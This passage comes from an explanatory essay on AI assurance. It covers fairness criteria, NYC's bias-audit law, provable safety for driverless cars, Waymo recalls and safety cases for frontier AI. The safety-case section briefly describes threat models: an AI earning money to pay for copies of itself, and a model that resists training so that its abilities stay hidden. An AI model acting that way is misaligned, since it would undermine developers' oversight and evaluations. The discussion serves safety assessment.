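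In an invented example, a repaid loan raises a borrower's score by 50 points, and a default lowers it by 100. The bank earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, so on average it profits only from people who are more than 80 per cent likely to repay. A borrower's score rises on average if the borrower is more than 67 per cent likely to repay.

Group B has 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 are 90 per cent likely to repay and the rest 50 per cent likely. Group A has 100 applicants, of whom 20 are 90 per cent likely to repay. Without a fairness rule, the bank lends to those 600 and those 20. Under demographic parity it lends to 60 per cent of each group, because it would lose more by turning away good customers in group B than by making 40 extra loans in group A. The effect on group A depends on how likely its other 80 applicants are to repay:

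| Other 80 applicants' chance of repaying | Change in group A's average score, no rule | Change under demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | +7 | +12 |
| 50% | +7 | −3 |

The bank makes the same number of loans to each group in both rows, so an audit of lending rates could not distinguish the two rows. But the rule helps group A in the first row and harms it in the second, where many people take on debts they cannot repay.

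Liu and colleagues proved that when a bank follows either demographic parity (lending to an equal share of each group) or equal true positive rates (lending to an equal share of the people in each group who would repay), the disadvantaged group's average credit score can rise, stay the same or fall. Neither criterion is better in every setting. Equal true positive rates can make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no fairness criterion. If the bank underestimates how well that group repays, the criteria cause harm in fewer cases.

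The model covers only one round of lending and assumes that an applicant's score stays the same after a refusal. It is therefore better evidence that a criterion does not guarantee long-term benefit than that any particular rule does harm.

### Several fair systems used together

A person rarely faces just one classifier. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) studied what happens when several systems, each fair on its own, affect the same people. In their main example, an employer and a seller of household goods compete for the only advertising slot on a web page.

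Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to show each of them its advertisement half the time. One is a new mother, and a household-goods seller bids to reach her 80 per cent of the time and the other person 20 per cent of the time. If the seller always outbids the employer, the new mother sees the job advertisement with probability 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent, and the other person with probability 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. This gap arises even though the employer treated them identically and the seller had a legitimate reason to treat them differently.

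Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two tasks with non-trivial measures of similarity, some individually fair classifiers become unfair when advertisers compete to reach the same person, whatever rule decides between the bids. Before looking at the person, the platform can instead choose at random which advertiser may bid. This preserves fairness, but each advertiser reaches fewer people.

An attempt to restore parity can hide the problem. If the employer notices that too few women see its advertisement, it may bid more for women in general. It then reaches many more women without children, so the totals for men and women match, but the household-goods seller still outbids it for mothers. A subgroup audit might not reveal this, because employers often do not have data on who has children, and in some places collecting it is illegal.

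Combining systems can also produce a false alarm. Suppose everyone in one group has a 75 per cent chance of admission to a college, while in another group half have a 100 per cent chance and half have a 50 per cent chance. Both groups average 75 per cent. If everyone applies to two such colleges, the chance of at least one offer is 93.75 per cent in the first group and averages 87.5 per cent in the second. The group averages are no longer equal, even though individuals' chances are closer together than before. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing the parts separately is not enough to show whether the whole system is fair.

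### Fairness and robustness

A buyer also cannot infer fairness from a guarantee about small changes to the input, or infer such a guarantee from fairness. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews evidence that improving either one can harm the other. Efforts to make a model fairer can leave training examples closer to the boundary between two labels, so smaller changes can alter the answer. Adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples) can widen the differences in accuracy between classes.

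In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) tried to achieve both properties at once. They trained models on 45,222 census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Their attacks altered numerical fields such as age and working hours. The table gives results for a simple model, logistic regression, on unaltered records. A positive gap means the rate was higher for men.

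| Training | Balanced accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.5% | 19.0 points | 12.2 points |
| Adversarial | 74.0% | 18.5 points | 17.3 points |
| Adversarial, with a limit on the parity gap | 69.1% | 9.1 points | −3.0 points |

Adversarial training limited how much attacks widened the gap in positive predictions. Under the strongest attack, the gap grew by 4.9 points for the standard model but only 0.7 for the adversarially trained one. However, adversarial training hardly changed the gap on unaltered records.

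Adding a limit on the parity gap roughly halved the gap, mostly by reducing positive predictions for men. But among people with high incomes, the model now correctly classified women slightly more often than men (a gap of −3.0 points). This reversal is uncertain for this model because the gap varied by more than four points between the three runs, though a small neural network showed a larger reversal of −8.7 points. The study uses only one dataset.

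Rivas and Frank also proved that demographic parity does not limit the gap in true positive rates. If half the men and half the women who apply to a firm are qualified, the firm can satisfy demographic parity by accepting only the qualified men and the unqualified women. It then accepts half of each group, but its true positive rate is 100% for men and 0% for women.

### New York City's Local Law 144

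The same limits affect a law that relies on a group criterion. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes Local Law 144 of 2021 as the first law in the United States to regulate automated tools for employment decisions. Employers in the city who use such a tool must commission a bias audit and publish the results.

According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the audit assesses the tool's potential disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity. The city's rules define a group's impact ratio as its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The ratio measures demographic parity. The rules also require ratios for combinations of sex with race and ethnicity, so an audit would expose the gerrymandered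 classifier that rejects every black woman.

The audit doesn't have to cover other groups that federal employment law protects. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) lists religion, disability, genetic information and, for workers aged 40 and over, age. Suppose a tool selects 192 of 800 younger applicants and 8 of 200 older ones, with equal numbers of men and women among the applicants and those selected in each age group. The selection rate is 24 per cent for younger applicants and 4 per cent for older ones, a sixth as high, but the published ratio for both sexes is 1.0. An older applicant who suspects age discrimination can still sue under federal law, but will find no evidence of it in the audit.

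The law also applies only to hiring and promotion, not to pay or dismissal, and only when a tool is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the tool's output is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides other conclusions. An employer who gives the tool's score the same weight as an interview may therefore not need an audit, even if the score decides every close case.

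Employers do not have to act on what they find either, and National Law Review notes that the city's guidance states this explicitly. A poor result may still matter in court, because New York State amended its human rights law in December 2025 to recognise claims based on discriminatory effect without proof of intent.

National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found significant gaps in the city's enforcement of Local Law 144. The audit reviewed enforcement and did not measure how many employers comply. Compliance is hard to judge from outside, because a job applicant cannot tell whether an employer that has published no bias audit uses no automated hiring tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, or is breaking the law.

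Enforcement of Local Law 144 may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more aggressive action from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, citing a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. The forecast is about the department's work in general, and a stricter department could still demand only the audits that the law requires.

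Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in covered employment decisions if the effect is to discriminate against a protected class, and from using ZIP codes as a stand-in for one. The law covers more groups than New York City's audit and addresses one form of redlining, but it does not give applicants a published number to check.

### The case for a narrow measure

Supporters of group criteria can reasonably argue that a narrow measure is better than none. Kearns and colleagues note that an auditor can check these criteria without making assumptions about the underlying population. Dwork and Ilvento, who found many of the flaws described above, agree that group criteria are appealing in practice because people can use them without first deciding how similar two individuals are.

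Demographic parity is particularly easy to check because it requires only the decisions. An employer cannot calculate its actual false negative rate because it never learns how well rejected applicants would have done the job. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends demographic parity when the recorded outcomes are unreliable or when regulations impose a standard, and both conditions are common in hiring. A published ratio of 0.5 also gives applicants, journalists and regulators a specific reason to ask questions. The argument over COMPAS became productive because both sides had calculated figures.

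The same paper warns that demographic parity is especially easy to game, as the firm that picked women at random did. A good ratio may also discourage people from asking further questions if they think a "bias audit" covers every kind of bias. So whether a narrow measure does more good than harm depends partly on what readers think it covers, which a law can easily influence. New York City could keep its impact ratio and require employers to print a notice beside it: "This audit compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. It does not cover age, disability or religion, or whether the tool chooses the best candidates."

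## Guaranteed Safe AI and the driverless car

Robustness certificates and fairness audits concern a classifier's outputs. Guaranteed Safe AI is a proposal to prove claims about the consequences of an AI system's decisions, such as whether a driverless car could injure anyone by turning left. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave this name to a family of research programmes with a common structure in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

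"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system. ChatGPT was evaluated for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade as engineers understood the theory better.

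### World model, specification and verifier

The guarantee depends on three components:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* checks the AI against the specification, using the world model to work out the consequences of its actions. It produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that other people can audit.

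An appendix states this formally. A policy π is a rule that chooses the AI's next action, possibly at random, based on everything the AI has observed and done so far. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The specification ψ gives every pair of policy and world model a score ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates this score, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range. For a driverless car, the score might be the probability of completing a journey without injuring anyone, and the permissible range might be everything above 0.9999999.

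Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide. For world models, level 0 is having none, level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, and level 4 is a model formally verified against the laws of physics. Level 5 also uses no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Verifiers range from ad hoc tests (level 1) to a proof short enough for people to read (level 10), and they require at least level 8 for a strong guarantee. A high level for one component doesn't compensate for a low level for another, because even a flawless proof about a car in an inaccurate simulator establishes only how the car behaves in that simulator.

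### A guarantee about a model

The score ψ(π, m) depends on the model m and not on the real world, so the guarantee holds only to the extent that the model is right. The paper considers a car that the verifier has proved meets its specification for n steps in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, the probability that the car meets the specification in reality is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one-second steps, the bound for an hour's driving is (1 − ε)³⁶⁰⁰.

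| Chance that the model is wrong at each step | Guarantee for one hour | Guarantee for ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.6% | 96.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 96.5% | 69.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69.8% | 2.7% |

These are lower limits, since an error in the model doesn't necessarily lead to an accident. But the proof doesn't give a value for ε, so engineers have to estimate it from experience, which may include very few of the rare events that matter most.

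Critics may object that the world is too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies. A model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. An AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate models are possible. And every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

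The second reply doesn't help much with driverless cars, which can kill people because they predict badly. And a more capable AI might have an accurate model that no human can audit. The third reply is stronger and close to Hall and colleagues' case for explicit threat models. It gives a regulator something specific to challenge, though it doesn't make the assumptions true.

### What the guarantee leaves out

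A correct proof can fail to prevent harm if the world model omits an event, if the specification omits a harm, or if the car on the road differs from the one in the proof.

If a world model contains no floods, a verifier could produce a valid proof that the car never drives into deep water. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. They also want it to handle Bayesian uncertainty, which engineers can express as a probability, and Knightian uncertainty, which they cannot.

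The specification can also have gaps. If it forbids collisions but doesn't mention emergency vehicles, a car can satisfy it while blocking a fire engine. The paper includes a definition of harm that could cover this case. Roughly, an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default level and an alternative action would have led to a better one. If the fire engine arrives ten minutes late and pulling over would have let it through, the car caused harm by staying put. But to apply the definition here, engineers must include the fire among the outcomes they model and choose the default level. The paper calls the definition a starting point.

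*Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) gives a subtler example. Suppose a car has to stay at least two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way, so the car measures a distance of more than two metres and records no problem. To recognise the near miss, the car would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still.

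Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once and letting outsiders examine them. AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two of them disagree. These methods should uncover missing harms, but they can't show that none remain. The paper also warns that an AI may satisfy a specification based on a measurable stand-in for harm in ways that still hurt people, especially if it is good at planning.

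Even a specification that captures everything the designers intended may not ensure safety. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI researchers often confuse safety with a system doing what its designers intended. Safety engineers also ask what harm a system may cause when it does exactly that. For example, a taxi company may want its cars to reach passengers quickly, but a car that does so may speed past a school.

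The deployed car can also differ from the verified one. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. In response, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a plan to build systems from simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a proof that it meets its specification and reveals tampering. Engineers would then combine these proofs into proofs about larger systems.

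Software updates create a more routine mismatch, because a proof about last month's version does not automatically cover this month's. According to the paper, new systems should take much less work to verify once the specifications and tools exist. Until then, a company that discovers a dangerous fault may have to choose between releasing an unverified repair quickly and leaving the fault in place while it updates the proof.

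### Overestimating what may happen

Dalrymple and colleagues guard against events missing from the world model mainly by making it overestimate what could happen. They recommend this where feasible, particularly for human behaviour, which is hard to predict accurately with a model that people can understand. The model contains a set of things a person might do rather than a single prediction, and the verifier has to check the specification against all of them.

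Suppose a car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. At a speed of v metres per second, it needs 0.5v + v²/10 metres to stop. A pedestrian is standing at the kerb. If the model predicts that she will stay there, the car may pass at any speed. If the model allows her to step into the road at any moment, the car must be able to stop before it reaches her.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Highest permitted speed |
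|---|---|
| 20 metres | 43 km/h |
| 5 metres | 18 km/h |
| 1 metre | 5.5 km/h |

The guarantee now covers a child chasing a ball and a man pushed off the kerb, even if the engineers didn't think of either case. In this respect it resembles the cryptographic assumption that covers every efficient attacker, and it does well on the scope test.

However, the permitted speed falls to zero as the car approaches a person, so the car can never pass anyone standing at a kerb. To make the car useful, the engineers have to restrict what people in the model can do, for instance by assuming that nobody moves faster than 3 metres per second. Someone riding an electric scooter at 7 metres per second is then outside the model. Overestimation therefore makes the model's boundary easier to state and can move it much further out, but the model still needs a boundary if the car is to be usable.

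### The operational design domain

Designers can also avoid difficult events by limiting where and when the car drives. Its operational design domain is the written set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which it may drive itself. Khlaaf points out that a car safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm.

Safety engineers usually define this domain before they write the detailed requirements. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report on research needs, explains that these engineers' methods ensure safety only in environments similar to those considered during design. The international standard ISO 21448 addresses the risks that arise when a vehicle has not malfunctioned but meets a situation it cannot handle.

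An operational design domain is a default rule, because the car may not drive itself in any condition outside it. If the domain is "motorways, in daylight, with no more than light rain, at up to 100 km/h", a passenger can easily tell that snow and country lanes are excluded. The passenger would find it harder to tell when light rain becomes heavy, so a good domain would give a rainfall limit in millimetres per hour.

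The car can enforce part of this rule itself. It can use a map to stay on motorways and can stay parked at night, whereas a downloaded language model can't block a use that its model card excludes. But conditions can change during a journey. If hail starts, the car has already left its domain, and the passenger may be asleep, so the car has to detect that it has left the domain, or is about to, and reach a safe state.

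Dalrymple and colleagues include this duty in their own example of a driverless car. Its specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules with an order of priority, and its world model is a set of traffic scenarios. While the car is driving, the system works as follows:

1. Monitors check whether the assumptions in the world model still hold.
2. If an assumption fails or is likely to fail, a backup system takes over.
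3. The backup system moves the car to a safe state. It has a smaller specification than the main system and makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

The backup is necessary because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. But the backup also has a world model, and therefore its own limits. If that model assumes there is somewhere to pull over, for example, the backup's guarantee may not hold on a narrow bridge. The monitor also has to detect the problem before the backup can take over.

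### Why detection cannot be guaranteed

A speedometer or a map is enough to detect some departures from the domain. Unfamiliar objects and conditions are much harder to detect. Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, states that "No method can guarantee to detect all novelty".

He argues that a neural network may not represent the differences a detector needs to recognise unfamiliar images. A detector typically measures how far a new image is from familiar ones. Distances between raw pixels are not useful for this, so engineers measure distances between the network's internal features instead. The network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If it was trained to tell cars from lorries, it may have learned nothing that distinguishes a lorry from an unfamiliar vehicle of similar shape.

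Dietterich illustrates this with a network trained on six of the ten classes of photographs in CIFAR-10. During training, the network moved images of the six known classes away from the centre of its feature space. Most images of the four unfamiliar classes stayed near the centre, where a detector could pick them out. But many landed among the known classes, and no detector relying on those features could have recognised them as new.

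Training on far more data makes a network more likely to detect unfamiliar objects, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Dietterich recommends networks that have learned to represent as much of the known world as possible, including artificial snow and rain. Such a network could have the features to distinguish a Onewheel, an electric board with a single wheel, from familiar objects even if it had never seen one.

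Even a good monitor may miss too many departures from the domain. Dietterich's slides give one death in 100 million hours as an example of an acceptable risk for a lorry on a motorway. Suppose a lorry leaves its domain once in 1,000 hours, and its monitor misses one departure in 100. The lorry then drives outside its domain unnoticed once in 100,000 hours. Even if it never kills anyone inside its domain, it meets the target only if at most one in 1,000 of these episodes causes a death. Engineers can measure the miss rate only on the kinds of departure they think to test.

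### The exchange over provably safe cars

A public exchange about driverless cars began with an online post, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*. Its author doesn't claim that Guaranteed Safe AI solves AI safety in general, but argues that engineers could build a car with a provably limited risk of causing crashes. The plan has three layers:

- The car's software runs on a microkernel, the small core of an operating system. Engineers can prove that a microkernel is free of certain errors, such as deadlocks.
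- The sensors have known failure rates, which engineers reduce through redundancy and error detection.
- The car follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal set of driving rules. According to the post, a car that obeys them will not cause an accident unless its sensors are wrong.

The driving itself might still depend on a neural network that nobody can verify. In that case, simpler verified code would block any command that broke the rules.

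The post defines safety as not causing accidents, because no car can prevent a reckless driver from hitting it. An edit adds exceptions for pedestrians who jump into the road away from a crossing, other illegal acts, and "acts of god" such as meteors and lightning. Readers can also apply the underlying idea of responsibility to threats that aren't on this exclusion list. For example, if someone removes a stop sign, the post holds that person responsible, as it would if a human had been driving.

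Dietterich replied that this is standard safety engineering, which works well for known hazards. The car's perception system must also detect when it is uncertain, and nobody can guarantee this for things it has never encountered. It is also impossible to list how every toddler, kangaroo or new kind of electric vehicle will move. He concluded that nobody can prove safety in an open world. He added that safety also depends on the organisation that maintains the cars, which may cut its budget or lose experienced staff.

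The post's author agreed that a general proof of safety in an open world is impossible, but denied that this undermines the narrower goal. By analogy, verified software is worth having even though it doesn't stop a fraudster from talking an employee into revealing a password. Dietterich then suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety proved under stated assumptions. Engineers could measure progress by how far they reduced those assumptions. The author welcomed the idea.

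The two sides therefore agree about the logic, but the condition that the sensors are right is a large assumption. The post treats sensor reliability as a largely solved problem of estimating failure rates. Khlaaf explains why this may not work for learned components. Hardware tends to fail at random, so engineers can measure how often it does, whereas software failures are systematic and recur under the same conditions.

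Redundancy is also less effective against systematic failures. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. But if thick spray blinds both of them in one encounter in 10,000, the combined failure rate is at least 100 times higher. The proof would remain valid because it applies only when the sensors are right, which they are not in the spray. A reader needs to know about this shared weakness to judge how useful the proof is.

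### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty driverless taxi operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 miles per hour. According to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026), floodwater from Salado Creek swept the car away, and crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo car had needed rescuing from high water in the city on 4 April.

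Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo's cars might detect standing water on faster roads and slow down but fail to stop. The recall covered 3,791 cars, and the agency estimated that all of them had the defect.

In a statement that IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) prints in full, Waymo describes "an area of improvement regarding untraversable flooded lanes specific to higher-speed roadways". As an interim remedy, the company tightened its limits on driving in bad weather, updated its maps and restricted access to areas where flash floods might occur. In May it was still working on further software safeguards.

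According to the regulator's account, the software recognised the hazard but the car didn't reach a safe state, which suggests that detection was not the main problem. An outsider can't tell whether the software underestimated the danger of the water, gave too little weight to avoiding it, or lacked a suitable backup. The interim remedy dealt with all three possibilities by narrowing the operational design domain so that the cars would encounter fewer floods.

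The flood reveals a problem with excluding "acts of god". A flood is a natural event for which no other driver is to blame, but a careful driver who sees one can stop. A car's designers should therefore exclude only the natural events that the car cannot avoid. The flood does not refute Guaranteed Safe AI, because the regulator's account doesn't involve a formal proof.

Cars can also fail to reach a safe state when many of them try at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times.

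According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but can ask the company to confirm that a choice is safe. During the blackout, Waymo received more requests than it could handle. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports the company's statement that its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals. Hundreds of cars waiting for advice can block a city's streets, even though one waiting car is only a minor nuisance. A proof about a single car would miss this problem unless its world model included the rest of the fleet and the limited number of people answering requests.

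More gaps have emerged since the flood. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past signs announcing closed ramps. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November 2026 because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Any experienced driver is familiar with closed lanes and police officers directing traffic, so the difficult cases are not limited to unusual events.

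### Research up to 2026

Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their agenda deserved "substantially more attention and resources". Dalrymple works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder. He and his colleagues present the most ambitious versions as long-term goals, but expect narrower products to be useful sooner, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

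Recent work on the separate components suggests that a full guarantee for an AI in an open environment is still some way off. World models have improved rapidly, but mostly as tools for planning and training. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a learned world model safe. Some models learn only what they need to earn rewards in a task, and may discard facts that matter for safety.

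The survey also describes how a planner that searches a model for the best action tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model estimates crash risk accurately for 999 routes out of 1,000 but wrongly rates a flooded road as the safest. Despite the model's excellent average accuracy, a planner that looks for the safest route will choose the flooded road every time. A verifier that relies on the same model would approve the choice.

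In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues observe that existing verification methods can't deliver provable guarantees for systems with learned components. Methods that prove a network robust to small changes, for example, can handle only a limited number of neurons or altered inputs. They propose statistical guarantees instead, which bound how often a system fails.

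A statistical guarantee depends on the operational profile, which is the probability that the car will meet each situation. Suppose a car fails on one dry journey in a million and one flooded journey in 1,000. If one journey in 10,000 involves a flood, the overall failure rate is about 1.1 in a million. If a wet season raises the share of flooded journeys to one in ten, the rate rises to about 101 in a million, although the car hasn't changed. Anyone who publishes such a guarantee should therefore include the mix of situations it assumes.

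In his 2025 slides, Dietterich is more optimistic about hazards that engineers already know. He describes an experiment in which a program altered the behaviour of simulated traffic to make a driving system crash, and collisions rose by 376 per cent. Retraining the system on the new scenarios then reduced collisions. For unknown hazards, he recommends that organisations keep looking for anomalies and near misses and be ready to redesign the system. This implies that people have to maintain safety after deployment and can't rely only on a proof completed beforehand.

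### Operational domains for general AI

Khlaaf proposed in 2023 that developers define operational design domains for other AI systems too, including general-purpose models that work with text and images. She argues that without such a domain, assessing a general model's risks is intractable because the model has so many possible applications. She draws a comparison with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no standard procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

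Her domains describe a system's use under five headings:

- the application, such as health, law or journalism;
- the people involved, including those who use the system and those whose data it processes;
- the "vector", the part of the system through which harm may arise, such as its training data or user interface;
- protected characteristics, such as age, race or disability;
- assets, such as data, money and computing power.

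Assessors consider how the headings interact and record each hazard with an entry under every heading. They then rate its severity and frequency and look for ways to reduce the risk. In one of Khlaaf's examples, developers train a skin cancer classifier on data that represents some groups poorly, so it is more likely to miss cancer in patients who are not white. The application is health, the vector is training data, and the protected characteristic is race. Khlaaf rates the severity as critical and the frequency as probable.

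This is more systematic than an out-of-scope list because the headings make assessors consider combinations they might otherwise miss. Readers can also see which kinds of variation the assessors considered. But Khlaaf calls the headings a baseline and encourages organisations to add others, so completing the form does not prove that the assessment is complete. She also does not say how to estimate the probability of each harm, which she regards as an unsolved problem for AI systems.

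The larger difficulty is that companies sell general-purpose models for open-ended use. Khlaaf would require a separate risk assessment for each intended application. Her taxonomy has 17 applications, 8 main roles for people, 6 main vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset, which gives 108,528 combinations. Many of these would be irrelevant to a given product. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise discharge letters could assess a manageable number, but a company that offers the same model to everyone could not narrow the list in this way.

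A general-purpose model would also struggle to detect that it had left its domain. A car can measure its speed and location, but a chatbot usually has only the text of the conversation. Suppose a company offers a chatbot for education and excludes medical advice. If a user asks how much paracetamol is dangerous, the chatbot can't tell whether she is studying for a nursing exam or has just found her child with an empty packet. Refusal isn't necessarily a safe state either, because if her child may have taken the tablets, she needs to be told to call for help.

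## Safety cases for frontier AI models

Companies that build general-purpose AI models cannot easily confine them to an operational design domain, but they still have to decide whether to release them. They can justify that decision with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in several safety-critical industries already write safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the practice to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

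A robustness certificate covers changes up to a certain size, but a safety case usually claims that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm by any route. A reader who thinks of a new threat can assume that the claim covers it, but it is harder to tell whether the argument does. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls safety cases "structured, defensible arguments", and the limits of such an argument often become clear only when someone attacks it.

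### How developers build a safety case

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, propose six steps, modelled on older methods for analysing how equipment fails:

1. Define the whole system, including its AI models, other software and human staff, and the setting in which it will operate.
2. Replace the vague claim that it "won't cause a catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights leaving the company's server.
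3. Justify assumptions about the setting, for example that companies allowed to fine-tune the model will obey the terms of service.
4. Divide the system into smaller parts, such as one AI agent and the program that monitors it.
5. Argue that each part is unlikely to cause any of the outcomes on its own.
6. Argue that the parts are also unlikely to cause them together.

The finished case claims that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period, the deployment window, is below a threshold such as 0.1 per cent. That claim covers every catastrophe, but steps 3 to 6 address only the outcomes specified in step 2. If a developer lists stolen weights and weapons of mass destruction but not the corruption of a country's bank records, steps 3 to 6 could be flawless and still not address it.

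Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe, which they illustrate with a diamond and a potential robber. Someone could argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant (inability), he is in jail (control), he does not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of a security service vouches for the diamond's safety (deference). Clymer and colleagues expect developers to begin with inability arguments and to need the other kinds as models become more capable.

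### The premises of an inability argument

An inability argument claims that an AI system could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even if its developer published the weights and removed every restriction. It relies on a red team, a group that looks for ways to cause harm, and on proxy tasks, safe tests that stand in for dangerous activities. The table lists the six premises given by Clymer and colleagues. The right column lists gaps, drawn partly from their discussion and partly from the wording of the premises.

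| Premise | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|
| The red team has identified strategies for causing the outcomes | Strategies the team missed |
| A system that fails the proxy tasks cannot carry out those strategies | Ways to carry out a strategy without the skill tested |
| The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning | Rare successes that a limited number of attempts did not reveal |
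| Fine-tuning reliably brings out the system's abilities | Methods absent from the training examples, too few examples, or a system that resists training |
| The system will remain incapable during the deployment window | Abilities it learns in use or gains when someone modifies it |
| The red team is competitive with users and AI systems at finding strategies | Attackers with better tools, and AI systems that find strategies people would not |

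In one of the paper's examples, an AI system earns money online to pay for copies of itself. The proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. A model that fails because it cannot complete the registration form might still earn money by selling stolen passwords, which requires no such account. The second premise would then be false even though the test result was correct.

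The fourth premise is difficult because a developer has to show that the model lacks an ability, not merely that it did not display it. Clymer and colleagues recommend having people perform the proxy tasks and then training the model on their demonstrations. If the model still fails, it probably cannot do the tasks, at least by the methods demonstrated. They acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand well when this inference holds.

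The sixth premise is meant to make a complete list of threats unnecessary. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams "will inevitably miss threat vectors", so they ask instead that the team be about as good at finding strategies as the people who might misuse the system. This standard is reasonable when the threat is a small criminal gang whose resources the developer can estimate, but it is harder to apply to an AI system that may search for strategies in ways the team cannot imitate. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the system's ability to plan, which adds another proxy task with the same weaknesses.

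They also recommend a margin of safety. If a model cannot carry out even a much easier version of a cyberattack, a modest improvement in the software around it is unlikely to make it dangerous. Like a certified radius, the margin covers unforeseen changes if they are small enough. However, unlike the distance between two images, which robustness researchers can calculate, the distance between two levels of hacking ability has no agreed unit.

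Clymer and colleagues rate this kind of argument as potentially strong for weak models but say it scales poorly to more capable ones. A model that could do half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities the argument has to rule out.

### A positive and a negative account of the same case

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that a company may have an impressive safety case that the person approving a release does not understand. Time pressure and AI-written documents make this more likely. Their method therefore pairs a positive account, which checks whether the argument is logical and well supported, with a negative account, which collects defeaters, meaning reasons that would undermine a step in the case if true.

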